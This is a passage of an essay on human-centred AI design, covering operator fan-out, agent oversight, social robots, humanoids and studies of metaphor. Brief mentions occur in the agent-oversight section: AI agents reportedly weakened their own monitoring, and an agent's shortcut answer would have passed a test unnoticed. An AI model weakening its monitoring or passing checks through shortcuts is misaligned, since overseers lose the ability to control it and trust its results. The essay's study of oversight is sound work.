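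The managers may not allow for this. If they assume she still catches nine faults out of ten, they will expect one fault to get through every 100,000 hours, which is five times too optimistic. They might then let the trucks drive faster or closer to people.

Experience in aviation is fairly encouraging. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace* describes a 2018 review by Strauch, who examined a series of incidents, mostly in aviation, and found that Bainbridge's ironies still held but that aviation had become safer as people learned more about dealing with them. Airline pilots practise emergencies in simulators, and each aircraft normally has two pilots. A port that wants similar results would have to pay for similar training, even though its operator may need those skills only a few times a year.

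Giving her more software may not solve the problem. A U.S. Air Force report on autonomy lists lower situation awareness among five recurring problems of automation, along with decision aids that slow people down, often without improving their accuracy as much as the designers had hoped.

### How many machines one person can run

The economic case for a control center usually depends on one operator running several machines. Researchers estimate the number with a measure called fan-out. Neglect time is how long a machine can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to get it working well again. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, give the formula:

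fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

While one machine runs by itself, the operator can attend to others. The neglect time divided by the interaction time is the number of other machines she can handle in that period, and the "plus one" is the original machine.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive an equivalent formula differently. They start with the share of an operator's time that one robot needs, which is its interaction time divided by the sum of its interaction time and neglect time. If each robot needs a quarter of her time, she can run four. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use a robot's activity time instead of its neglect time, so figures for one can't be used in the formula for the other.

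On a clear day, a port truck might run for 20 minutes before it needs 4 minutes of help. The operator's fan-out is 20 ÷ 4 + 1 = 6. Each truck takes 4 minutes of her time in every 24, so six trucks keep her busy for the whole 24 minutes.

Then fog comes in and the trucks' sensors work badly. Each truck now needs help after 5 minutes, and the problems are harder, so each takes her 10 minutes. Her fan-out falls to 5 ÷ 10 + 1 = 1.5, which means she can properly look after only one truck. If the fog covers the whole yard, the six trucks need 60 minutes of attention in every 15, which is work for four operators. A port that hired one operator based on clear days would have to park most of its trucks. A calculation for a normal day is a poor guide to staffing, especially when the same event can affect every machine at once.

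The estimate of six trucks was too high even for the clear day. Cummings and Mitchell call the formula an ideal upper bound and cite studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. With a limit of 70%, the port operator could handle only four trucks. The formula also leaves out the time a truck waits because the operator is helping another truck or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the interaction time before dividing. If each truck waits 4 minutes on average, the operator's fan-out on a clear day is 20 ÷ 8 + 1 = 3.5.

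In their drone simulation, including waiting times reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. Loss of situation awareness was the main source of delay. The prediction still fell by 36% in a highly automated version where the operator stepped in only for exceptions. This connects fan-out with Endsley's conundrum, because more automation lengthens the neglect time but can also make the operator slower to notice trouble.

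Operators' beliefs about the machines matter too. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, distinguish between how long a robot can manage alone and how long the operator thinks it can. If she thinks a truck needs checking every 10 minutes when it could run for 20, she wastes time checking it too often. If she thinks it can run for 40, it may stand idle for 20 minutes before she looks. In their study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots a person could run.

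A high fan-out is not always good, either. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen a robot's neglect time just by slowing the robot down. The port's operator could run more trucks at half speed, but each would deliver fewer containers. Olsen and Goodrich recommend that interface designers concentrate on the effort of each interaction. If a better display let the operator solve a truck's problem in 2 minutes instead of 4, her ideal fan-out on a clear day would rise from 6 to 11.

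### Machines that act too fast for an operator

An airbag has to start inflating within a few hundredths of a second, and a pacemaker has to respond to a missed heartbeat at any hour. Both need assured autonomy because they would be useless if a person had to make each decision.

Devices such as pacemakers and airbags still need supervision over longer periods. A doctor chooses a pacemaker's settings, reviews its records and changes the settings if they no longer suit the patient. Early airbags in the United States saved many adults but killed some children in low-speed crashes. The official crash tests had used dummies the size of an average man, so they had not assured children's safety. Investigators noticed the deaths after the airbags were on sale, and manufacturers responded with gentler airbags and ways to switch them off.

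Automatic limits can also give people time to supervise even the trading algorithms that *Human-controllable AI* describes as too fast for traders. US stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, unless this happens near closing time. Software can stop the market quickly enough, and people can then use the halt to find out what is going on.

A control center also needs assurance, because operators depend on its screens and alarms. In August 2003, the alarm software in an Ohio electricity company's control room stopped working, and for more than an hour the operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the network was healthy. Failures in the network spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. AI agents may themselves interfere with the systems that monitor them. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's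 disclosure that agents had weakened their own monitoring.

### What overseeing AI agents takes

Port trucks can take only a few actions, and an operator can see most of these actions on a map. AI agents that write code or analyse data are harder to follow. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, examines what overseeing them involves. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary research tasks.

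Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight has four components. Users need to know what the agent can and can't do, observe what it is doing, control how it works, and intervene in time when it goes wrong. A pause button meets only part of the last requirement, because users also have to recognise when to press it. In the systems Passi and Singh saw, builders had put more effort into intervention than into knowledge and observation. Passi and Singh think one reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of the agent's work.

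Users can exercise some oversight before the agent starts by limiting its access to files, setting a budget or telling it which method to follow. The scientists disagreed about how much to specify. A short prompt left the agent free to make bad assumptions, but a detailed one took more effort to write and could reveal so much of the method that the agent's success proved little. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the short prompt, but the detailed one used more computing and so cost more.

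Oversight during the work depends on finding something a person can check quickly. One task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. Ryo, the lead researcher, used a graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines didn't alternate, something was wrong with the data or the analysis.

The graph couldn't reveal every error. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. An agent that moved data between them without adjusting for this would shift every label by one video frame, an error small enough that the graph would still look plausible.

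People can also check the work afterwards, but the records may be very long. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to work out which US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. Asking an agent to explain itself is quicker, but Passi and Singh warn that the explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

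Passi and Singh therefore want builders to let users click on part of a result and see the steps behind it. They want organisations that use agents to decide in advance who can stop one, and to give that person enough time, training and authority. Otherwise, they argue, users will take the blame for failures they had no real chance to prevent. This advice is sensible and fits what Bainbridge and Endsley found in older automation. But Passi and Singh didn't measure how many errors each form of oversight caught, and much of their evidence comes from specialists whose job was to look for an agent's mistakes. An office worker busy with her own work would probably miss more.

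Even the specialists nearly missed one mistake. They had asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate the averages for each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them. Its answer fell within the permitted margin of error and would have passed the test. The team found the mistake only when they examined the agent's steps.

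The shortcut worked because that fly happened to be close to the average. If three flies speed up by 1, 2 and 3 millimetres per second when the light comes on, the average is 2, and an agent that looks only at the middle fly will get the right answer. The team could catch this shortcut automatically by adding a test in which no single fly is close to the average. They know to add it only because someone read through the agent's work.

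## Social robots and active appliances

Shneiderman suggests putting a small dishwasher beside or under the table so that an older person can slide her own plates into it after dinner. Designers who think first of AI might instead propose a robot that carries the plates to the dishwasher, but he thinks that would erode her agency, which the small dishwasher would preserve. The small dishwasher won't help if her hands shake too badly to lift a plate. For people who need more support, he looks first to other people, such as Meals on Wheels volunteers, who can check on them and perhaps clear the table.

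The robot and the small dishwasher illustrate his fourth pair of metaphors, social robots and active appliances.

### A character or a task

The designer of a social robot has to create a character with a face, a voice or a way of moving that people can read. Each of these raises expectations. People tend to assume that a robot with eyes can see them, that one with a voice can follow a conversation, and that one with hands can pick up a cup. They will be disappointed if the robot can't do what its features suggest.

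Even the outline of a robot's body needs careful design. eWeek's *1X’s $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* quotes Sleeper, who works on the home robot NEO at 1X: "A body envelope really quickly either gets sexualized or scary." He says broad shoulders seem threatening and a narrow waist looks "a little too sexy". In ISPR's *MASA presence* (2026), the media researcher Sundar describes the "uncanny valley" effect, in which a robot that looks very human, but not quite human enough, repels people.

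Advertising can raise expectations further. Digital Journal's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026) reports the promise that such a robot "will love you unconditionally". Engineers have no test for whether a robot loves its owner, although they can test whether it recognises the owner's face.

The designer of an active appliance starts with a bounded task and looks for a form that suits it. One example from Shneiderman's lecture slides is the rice cooker. While there is free water in the pot, the temperature stays near 100°C. Once the rice has absorbed the water, the temperature rises, and a thermostat turns the heat down. The cook only has to measure the rice and water and press a switch, and she doesn't expect the appliance to do anything but cook rice.

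The drawback is that an appliance usually does only part of a chore. The rice cooker doesn't wash the rice, and a dishwasher can't fetch a cup from the bedroom. A household also needs a different machine for each job and room for them all.

### Mumford and the laundry of 1880

Shneiderman's main argument for appliances rests on the obstacle of animism, which Lewis Mumford described in *Technics and Civilization* (1934). Mumford thought as long as people expected a tree or a ship to behave like a living creature, they could hardly "isolate as a mechanical sequence the special function" they wanted a machine to serve. In *Laying the Groundwork for The Machine*, Henderson interprets this to mean that inventors had to abstract the function from the animal that performed it.

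Mumford uses flight as one example. A bird's wings provide both lift and thrust, but inventors made little progress with machines that flapped. Successful aeroplanes used a fixed wing for lift and a propeller for thrust, so engineers could improve each separately. Mumford concluded that a realistic imitation of a person or animal is "the most ineffective kind of machine". He noted that the French inventor Vaucanson is better known in the history of technology for his loom than for his mechanical duck.

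Shneiderman's version of the argument uses laundry as its example. Someone trying to automate laundry in 1880 by copying the person who did it might have built a mechanical figure that picked up one garment at a time, soaped it, scrubbed it on a washboard, rinsed it and hung it on a line. Modern machines instead tumble a whole load in a drum and dry it with spinning and warm air. Cleaning clothes requires moving water and detergent through the fabric, which a drum does without fingers.

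The example benefits from hindsight. By 1880 inventors had patented washing machines with hand-cranked drums, so the obstacle can't have been very serious. The washing machine also left much of the work to people, who still sort, load, carry and fold the clothes. Shah (2026), in *Dancing robots don’t impress me. Show Me the Laundry*, says he will save his standing ovation for a machine that opens his dryer, finds the second sock and folds the fitted sheet, and that he would want to know who was responsible if it shrank his favourite shirt.

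Companies have tried to make appliances that fold laundry. The Japanese company behind Laundroid, a wardrobe-sized machine that took several minutes to fold a T-shirt, went bankrupt in 2019. FoldiMate, an Israeli competitor, closed a couple of years later. A washing machine can treat a sock and a sheet alike, but folding depends on each item's shape and how it is lying. Mumford's method works best when one simple process can handle every item, and nobody has found such a process for folding.

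Designers can have a practical reason, beyond habit, to give a robot a humanlike body. Stairs, taps, door handles and brooms suit human bodies, so a robot that has to use all of them may need something like a human's height, reach and grip. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes a company betting that humanoids can succeed in cluttered homes where earlier automation struggled. The practical argument supports arms and hands much better than a face or a name, and it doesn't require human legs. Voxel, a planned home robot covered in *Media Monitor* (2026), has Z-shaped legs that fold so that it can reach low shelves.

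Animistic thinking can also affect the choice of a single component. In *On AI Anthropomorphism*, Arbues quotes an essay in which Shneiderman criticises Elon Musk for reasoning that Teslas could drive with cameras alone because people drive with their eyes. Shneiderman calls this a "deadly design mistake", since radar and laser sensors can measure distances that must be inferred from camera images. Musk could defend using only cameras as cheaper, but people's reliance on their eyes is a poor reason to leave out a useful sensor.

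### The product record

Shneiderman supports the argument with a list of products that imitated people or animals and did badly. The table adds other reasons each might have failed.

| Product | What happened | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Postal Buddy, a friendly kiosk for US post offices | 183 installed out of a planned 10,000 | A dispute with the Postal Service; a service people rarely needed |
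| Clippy, Microsoft's animated paper clip | Microsoft turned it off by default in 2001 | It interrupted people with advice they didn't want |
| Jibo, a talking table-top robot | The company shut down in 2018, about a year after deliveries began | It cost $899, far more than a smart speaker |
| Kuri, a small home robot on wheels | Its maker, part of Bosch, cancelled it in 2018 | Bosch couldn't find a place for it in its business |
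| Henn na Hotel in Japan, staffed largely by robots | It had removed more than half of its 243 robots by early 2019 | Poor speech recognition; robots that made work for the staff |
| Pepper, a child-sized humanoid | 15,000 sold; SoftBank paused production in 2020 | A high price and few useful tasks |

Active appliances include washing machines, dishwashers, cash machines and the Roomba, a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner that iRobot introduced in 2002. By 2025 iRobot had sold more than 50 million robots, over 3,000 for every Pepper by Shneiderman's count. But a Roomba costs a few hundred dollars and cleans the floor, while Pepper cost thousands and mostly greeted people, so the sales figures don't show how much appearance mattered.

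Postal Buddy is the most instructive case because the Postal Service later installed plain kiosks for some of the same customers. Goodman's patent application, *Change of address system and method of using same*, covers a service that most people need only when they move house. Engestrom, who studied the kiosk's rise and fall, says its designers still considered it a wonderful piece of technology. The company sued the Postal Service and received $50 million in a settlement. A contract dispute could have ended the project whatever customers thought of the kiosk's manner, so it is hard to treat the figure of 183 simply as evidence of what they thought.

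The target of 10,000 doesn't show much either. According to Government Technology, the Postal Service was soon working with other agencies on a different network, which might also have exceeded 10,000 kiosks if market tests had gone well.

The plain kiosks that eventually arrived let customers weigh parcels and print postage, but they had problems too. Around 2007 the agency's inspector general found that as many as half of some 2,500 machines were falling short of minimum expectations, and Lawrence Journal-World's *Automated postal machines delayed* reports that the Postal Service was moving 145 of them to other offices. In 2014 the inspector general found that customers still used the kiosks much less than the service wanted, and blamed inconsistent signs and poor locations. *Postal kiosk*, a local column, attributes the problem in Albany to a kiosk that often didn't work.

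The plain kiosks survived, though. USPS's *Self-service success* (2015) puts their total revenue at more than $5 billion, or about $2 million per kiosk. Many customers would otherwise have bought the same postage at the counter, so this is not all extra income. The plain kiosks still did much better than Postal Buddy, but they came a decade later, when people were more used to paying machines by card, and they sold something customers needed more often.

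### Other explanations for the failures

Similar problems affect the rest of the list. Jibo went on sale in 2017, when a basic Amazon Echo cost about $50 and could already play music, set timers and answer questions. Jibo could also turn its head and dance, but few buyers thought this was worth another $850. Jibo would probably have failed at that price even without a face.

Clippy's main fault was its timing. Microsoft's researchers had worked on software that estimated how much help each user needed, but the version that shipped had no lasting record of what the user already knew, so it kept offering help to people who didn't need it. A plain text box that appeared just as often would have annoyed them too, though perhaps less than an animated paper clip with a face.

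At the Henn na Hotel, a doll in each bedroom mistook snoring for a request and woke guests to ask them to repeat it. This supports Shneiderman's preference for appliances over social robots, because a light switch would have done the job better. But the hotel's luggage carriers, which were plain machines on wheels, also did badly. They could reach only about two dozen of the roughly 100 rooms and had trouble in rain and snow.

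People may also object to what a robot represents. ISPR quotes Sundar's view that people who attack delivery robots are often reacting to automation, inequality or surveillance more than to the robot. If so, redesigning the robots without faces wouldn't win them over.

Shneiderman compared conspicuous failures among social robots with some of the most successful appliances of the past century, so the contrast depends as much on his choice of examples as on why they failed or succeeded. He could have included failed appliances such as Laundroid or Juicero, an internet-connected juice press whose maker closed in 2017. He could also have included Furby, a furry talking toy that cost about $35 and sold around 40 million in its first three years. His 2021 essay does allow for toys, calling human-like social robots "novelties, mostly confined to entertainment". But Furby's sales show that a lifelike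 manner doesn't stop people from buying a cheap product that does what they want.

Commercial success is now a poor argument for the Roomba's design. Amazon gave up its plan to buy iRobot in January 2024 because European regulators opposed it. Cheaper and often more capable Chinese vacuums took much of the market, and American tariffs raised iRobot's costs. In December 2025 the company filed for bankruptcy and agreed to be taken over by Picea, the Chinese manufacturer that built its vacuums. iRobot lost to other vacuums without faces, so its bankruptcy doesn't show that a robot vacuum should have one, and the bankruptcy of Jibo's maker is equally weak evidence against faces.

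### PARO, a robot for company

PARO is a robotic baby seal with white fur, which the Japanese engineer Takanori Shibata developed mainly for people in care. It has sensors for touch, light, sound and temperature, and it moves, blinks and cries when someone strokes it or talks to it. It costs roughly $6,000. US regulators classified it as a medical device in 2009. Shibata first tried a cat, but people compared it with real cats and were disappointed. People expect less of a robotic baby seal because few of them have held a real one.

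PARO, the robot seal, is the hardest case for Shneiderman's preference for active appliances over social robots. Mumford advised designers to isolate the function and discard the human or animal form, but PARO's function is to be pleasant company. If a designer removed the seal's face, fur and responses, an appliance would have no task left to do.

In the best trial of PARO, published in 2017, Wendy Moyle and colleagues tested whether the robotics helped. They randomly assigned 28 Australian care homes, with 415 residents who had dementia, to three groups. Residents in the first group spent 15 minutes alone with PARO three times a week for ten weeks. The second group had a PARO with its robotic features switched off, which made it a soft toy, and the third received their usual care.

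People looked at and talked to the working PARO more than they did the toy. Observers coding video also saw more pleasure and less agitation with PARO than with usual care, though a standard agitation questionnaire showed no difference among the three groups. PARO did better than the toy only on engagement. An economic analysis of the same trial found that the toy was slightly better value for reducing agitation.

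These results partly support each side. Residents benefited from something that looked like an animal, which an appliance such as a dishwasher couldn't replace, but most of the benefit didn't depend on sensors or motors. Every toy in the trial was a seal, so the results can't show whether a cushion of the same size and softness would have worked as well.

In a pilot trial that Lihui Pu and colleagues published in 2020, 43 people with dementia and chronic pain either spent 30 minutes with PARO five days a week for six weeks or had usual care. Observers saw fewer signs of pain in the PARO group, which also needed less of the medication that staff give on request. The groups did not differ significantly in staff ratings of pain or in measures of agitation, anxiety or depression. This trial had no toy group, so its results don't separate the robot's effects from the comfort of holding something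 soft.

Healthcare studies have used many social robots besides PARO. *Human-centered AI with focus on Human-robot interaction* (Mortezapour and Vitiello, 2025) reports more than 89 models, used for purposes such as distributing medication, encouraging exercise and calming children during medical procedures. A character is more useful for some of these purposes than for others. A child having an injection may need the distraction it provides, but a locked dispenser with an alarm might be enough for handing out tablets.

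### Comparisons that hold the task constant

Experiments can separate the effect of a human-like form from the effects of price and usefulness, which product histories can't do. The broadest summary is a 2021 meta-analysis by Eileen Roesler and colleagues, which combined 78 studies of human-like features in robots, with about 6,000 participants. On average, the features had a medium-sized positive effect on how people perceived and responded to robots. They helped most consistently when the robot's purpose was social. But Roesler and colleagues found no positive effect on task performance, perceived safety or empathy.

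That is close to what Shneiderman would predict for useful products, and it explains why a designer who tests only whether people like a robot can commit Nass's fallacy. But finding no benefit doesn't show that a face does harm. If a face doesn't reduce performance and people enjoy it, a company may reasonably include it, provided it adds little to the price.

A few studies have tested something closer to the choice between the airport robot and the kiosk. In 2015 Jordan Mann and colleagues had people receive healthcare instructions from either a robot or a tablet. People responded more positively to the robot, trusted it more and were more eager to use it again. The study measured reactions to a single session, so it doesn't show whether people would have followed the instructions for months, or whether a clinic should pay for the robot.

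Studies in education report larger effects. Mortezapour and Vitiello describe a 2023 meta-analysis of 17 randomised studies that estimated the effect of educational robots, compared with other teaching technologies, at 0.57 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.65). If scores follow a bell curve, the average student taught with a robot would do better than about 72% of those taught without one. However, the robots affected students' attitudes towards the subject more than their test scores. The term "educational robot" also often includes programmable kits with no face, so the average doesn't measure the value of a social character.

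No experiment of this kind has compared a humanoid that pushes a vacuum cleaner with a robot vacuum in the same homes over several months. That comparison would test Shneiderman's preference better than another failed start-up would, particularly if it measured cost, the time residents spent helping each machine, and the jobs each left undone.

### Humanoids in 2026

In 2020 Shneiderman could treat humanoid robots mainly as research projects and publicity. They are now on sale, though in small numbers. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 shipped worldwide in 2025. According to IDC, another research firm, manufacturers shipped about 20.6 million robot vacuums in 2024, roughly 1,600 times as many.

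Production is growing. *Media Monitor* reports that Tesla has begun making its first production-quality Optimus humanoids, that the Chinese company Unitree lists its H2 at $29,900, and that a New York start-up is taking $200 deposits for Voxel. Voxel should cost about $20,000, but it still needs a major redesign, and American deliveries won't start before 2028. A former Pixar animator is advising on Voxel's personality.

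Some humanoids already do paid or practical work. Six made by AgiBot ran a shop in Shanghai for 24 hours in a livestreamed trial, serving customers, preparing food and restocking shelves. A vending machine would have sold drinks more cheaply, but someone would have had to restock it. Tech Times UK's *Even Robots Can Get Fired* (2026) reports a total of 1,730 tasks, or about one every five minutes for each robot if all six worked throughout. Two of the robots failed their assessments after struggling with cleaning and stock-taking.

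Homes are harder for robots, and home robots still depend heavily on people. When 1X opened orders for NEO in October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month, Fortune (2025) reported that customers would schedule chores in an app and a remote operator would carry them out. Fortune suggested that the $20,000 price might be good value because a weekly cleaner at $220 a visit would cost as much in under two years, but this comparison assumes that NEO can do everything the cleaner does.

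In January, 1X (2026) announced a model that it said would let NEO turn any request into a new ability, even with objects it had never encountered. However, OODAloop's *1x neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* notes that 1X had not specified which jobs NEO would do without help. In July, Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, described hands that can sense touch and control their force, but still saw a need for reliable autonomy. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* reports that the factory's first robots went to internal testing before customers. In October, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described a robot that was on sale but still controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset.

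Cleaning services also rent out robots that human operators partly control. In San Francisco, Tau Robotics charges $30 an hour for a humanoid that vacuums, wipes counters and takes out the trash. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reports that each robot costs $50,000 to make, wears a company uniform and has a name such as Chelsea or Elon. Tau would need about 1,670 paid hours to recover that cost, before paying for operators, transport or repairs. According to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*, an adult has to stay home for the whole visit. A competitor, Gatsby, charges $150 per visit, and Geekspin's *The Jetsons future is here, robots will clean your home for $150* reports that its remote operators can also take over the harder parts of the job.

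In KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*, Tau's chief executive says a human operator and AI jointly control each robot. By Shneiderman's definitions, Chelsea is a tele-bot that looks like a social robot. The name and uniform direct the customer's attention to the machine, but she might want to know about the operator, who can see into her kitchen. This arrangement could be temporary, because 1X and others use the operators' work to train software meant to replace them.

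Manufacturers' videos don't clarify how much of the work operators do. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from six humanoid makers in October. Three, all from the company Figure, described the robot as acting autonomously, and one was partly labelled. Five gave no indication, and Token Runner couldn't check the last. No video indicated when a person was steering.

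Shneiderman's expectations from 2020 and 2021 have mostly held for the home. Appliances still do nearly all the automated housework, and humanoids remain expensive and rare. Tele-operated devices have spread, as he expected, though he probably did not expect so many of them to be human-like. His description of human-like robots as novelties is beginning to look dated for shops and factories, but it still fits some of their public appearances. Digital Journal's *Humanoid AI robot seeks to win over skeptical New Yorkers* (2026) describes one such appearance, in which a humanoid surprised onlookers by walking down Fifth Avenue on 3 December.

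### Talking cylinders and vacuum cleaners with names

Shneiderman made one exception in 2021 for voice interfaces, which he said were succeeding as a consumer product. Amazon's first Echo was a plain black cylinder, which suits his taste in appliances, but it responded to a woman's name and spoke in a woman's voice. Most people use such speakers for simple tasks like setting timers and playing music, but in a Grinnell College poll, 22% of participants said they frequently or occasionally held conversations with their smart speaker.

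1X is returning to a design with a face. *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a NEO head without a body that could sit on a mantelpiece and control the lights and other devices. It would do much the same job as the cylinder. If both went on sale at a similar price with the same software, their sales would allow a comparison of the two designs that Jibo and the Echo did not.

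Chatbots fit this pair even less neatly. They can be friendly, apologise and say "I", so they have most of the features of social robots that concern Shneiderman, yet many have neither a face nor a body. Their popularity weakens any general claim that people reject machines with a social manner, but it doesn't support giving machines humanoid bodies, since chatbots do without them.

Users can also give a machine a character themselves. In a 2007 study called "My Roomba Is Rambo", Ja-Young Sung and colleagues interviewed owners who gave their vacuum cleaners names and genders and worried about them getting stuck. Office workers had earlier named the Mailmobile, a cart that delivered mail by following an almost invisible chemical trail on the carpet. Billingham, in *Love Letters*, records that the manufacturer made more than 4,000, and that workers chose names like R2-D2 and Happy Honker. One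 Chicago office decorated its robots so much that it had to limit the decorations to name plates and small touches such as Mickey Mouse faces.

Schnapp thinks that conceiving of robots as human doubles produces robots that fail, and he proposes calling robots "social appliances". The phrase describes the Mailmobile well. Its designers gave it a bounded task and no personality, so people had no grounds to judge it as a failed companion when it bumped into a desk. The people who worked alongside it grew fond of it without the manufacturer having to add a voice.

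## How metaphors affect users and designers: the studies

The Mailmobile's manufacturer gave it no personality, but office workers gave it one, so a designer's metaphor doesn't fully determine how people see a machine. Shneiderman's preference for tools depends on three claims that people often treat as one: that a metaphor changes what users expect, that it changes what designers build, and that designs on the tool side work better. Each could be true without the others. If an airport renamed its talking robot "the information machine", travellers might expect less of it, though its software would be the same. A team could also start from the idea of a kiosk and build one that works badly.

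### What users expect

The evidence is best for the claim about users. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) asked people to plan a holiday with a chatbot's help. They told participants that the bot was modelled on a "trained professional travel assistant", a "shrewd travel executive", an "inexperienced teenager" or a "toddler", and gave a control group no description. The bot was really a trained customer-support worker who didn't know which description the participant had read, so any consistent difference in the ratings came from the description.

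In the first experiment, 140 participants rated the bot on five-point scales. Before the chat, expected usability was higher for competent-sounding bots than for those described as a teenager or toddler (3.10 against 2.41). After the chat, the competent-sounding bots were rated less usable than the others (3.58 against 4.02). Participants were also more willing to keep using a bot that had sounded incompetent (4.25 against 3.42). Khadpe and colleagues explain this by contrast. People judge a system against what they expected, so they are impressed when a bot described as a toddler can book flights.

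A second experiment, with 120 people, added descriptions of intermediate competence. Only the toddler description had a clear advantage, which suggests that a company gains little from slightly modest claims. In a third experiment, 80 people read a description without using the bot, and they were much more interested in trying bots described as competent (2.95 against 1.5). Calling a product a toddler may therefore please the people who use it but attract fewer users.

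All of these metaphors were kinds of people, so the experiments don't compare a person with a tool. They may still be a warning for Shneiderman, because "supertool" also sets high expectations. The bot always performed at a human level, in a conversation of 15 to 20 minutes, so a modest description might not help a product that really is as limited as a toddler.

Wording can also affect who gets credit. After an AI-generated portrait sold at Christie's for $432,000, *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) examined how people assign credit and responsibility for such work. The Max Planck Society's *When artificial intelligence creates art* reports that almost 600 people took part. On average, those who saw the AI as human-like and not merely as a tool thought that the AI deserved recognition instead of the people involved. Epstein and colleagues could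 make the AI seem more or less human-like by describing it as an agent or as a tool, so an artist who wants credit for her work has a reason to call her software a tool.

### Sliders that did nothing

Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025), in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, compared a tool with an agent more directly. They built three programs that help people write fiction. All three sent the writer's text to the same language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, with the same instruction to continue it by a paragraph, but each presented this feature differently.

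| Program | Metaphor | What the writer saw |
|---|---|---|
| Wordsworth | Agent | A robot icon and a chat window; the new text appeared letter by letter, as if someone were typing |
| Autowrite | Tool | Menus for tone and style, and sliders for "creativity" and "verbosity" |
| Magic Quill | Magic | One button with a sparkling quill; the new text faded in |

Autowrite's menus and sliders had no effect on the text. Carrera and colleagues used this deception to keep the three programs equal. Wordsworth's chat replies were scripted, and it couldn't discuss the story or change its style.

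Eighteen writers, nine of them professionals, each used one program for 15 minutes and then gave an interview. Five of the six people with Autowrite treated the menus and sliders as important means of control. One said being able to change the settings made her more confident. Another turned down the verbosity and creativity halfway through and noticed that the sliders "didn't really seem to make much difference". Some stopped trying to write a finished piece and started experimenting. A novelist compared this to trying out a synthesizer for the first time.

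Autowrite's sliders completely failed Shneiderman's test of controllability, yet they reassured some users. Asking users whether they feel in control is therefore not enough to judge a control panel. A trial of Shneiderman's 2026 control panel should check whether ticking a box changes the text as intended, as well as whether users like having the boxes.

Other writers felt in control for reasons unrelated to the panel. Five said they had steered the AI with the text they had already written, and three of these five were using Autowrite. Some felt in control because they could delete or rewrite whatever the AI produced. All three programs allowed this, so for these writers the ordinary text editor mattered more than the metaphor.

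The study's title comes from a story one writer told about pancake mix in the 1950s. He said buyers felt they were cheating when they only had to add water, so the makers told them to add an egg as well. Carrera and colleagues wanted to know what similar contribution makes writers feel that a text written with AI is theirs. Some writers felt this if the style was theirs, some if they had supplied the ideas, and some, including a poet who said he needed to have "sweated it out", only if they had worked hard on the text.

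Carrera and colleagues conclude that the agent metaphor drew attention to ideas such as plot and character. They suggest that a chat window makes people expect to discuss the story, even when the program can't. A comedy writer who used Wordsworth complained that an AI can't defend its choices as his human collaborator does.

The evidence for this effect of the agent metaphor is weak. Non-professional writers tended to stress ideas whichever program they used, while professionals tended to stress wording. According to the study's list of participants, two of the people quoted in support of the effect were non-professionals who used Wordsworth, and another had used Autowrite. With only six people per program, the effect of the metaphor is hard to separate from differences among the writers. The finding about the sliders is more convincing because people described using controls that the other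 two programs didn't have.

### What designers build

There is much less evidence that a metaphor changes what designers build. Tong writes that a team that thinks it is making a tool will prioritise human control and explanations, while one that thinks it is making a partner may prioritise autonomy and fluent conversation. This is plausible, but he gives no data. Team Agent, the office agent, has a friendly persona that fits the claim, but no second team built the same agent as a tool for comparison.

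Carrera and colleagues also reviewed 12 commercial writing products in May 2024. Ten had tool-like features, nine had magical ones such as wands and sparkles, and seven had agent-like ones, so the average product used about two of the three styles. Designers apparently combine metaphors, though a review of finished products can't show which one they started with.

Only one empirical study has used Shneiderman's own pairs. In *Exploring AI Problem Formulation with Children via Teachable Machines*, Dwivedi, Elsayed-Ali and colleagues (2024) asked ten children aged 8 to 13 to invent a machine they could train. Each child worked with an adult on a large storyboard. The researchers then sorted the ideas using all four pairs, and most fell on the side Shneiderman prefers.

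Seven of the ten ideas were supertools, including a bracelet for cheerleaders that would detect a fall and inflate a mat. Eight had features of control centers, including a hologram of a house that showed its security cameras, and eight were active appliances. Only one, a robot bodyguard invented by a boy called Adrian in the study, resembled a teammate, and it was the only one the researchers classed purely as an intelligent agent. It would read minds, insult bullies and correct its own mistakes, but Adrian worried that a large robot with a mind of its own "might turn against me".

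Two ideas fitted both sides of the first pair. Brian's glasses were a supertool because they would show him the answer to any maths problem, but he also expected them to know everything already and never make a mistake. Alan's "Mr. Crab", a device on the wall, would recognise his emotions about as well as a person could, but when he was sad it would call his mother to comfort him instead of doing so itself. The study is inconsistent here, since it later says that only Brian's idea combined the two sides.

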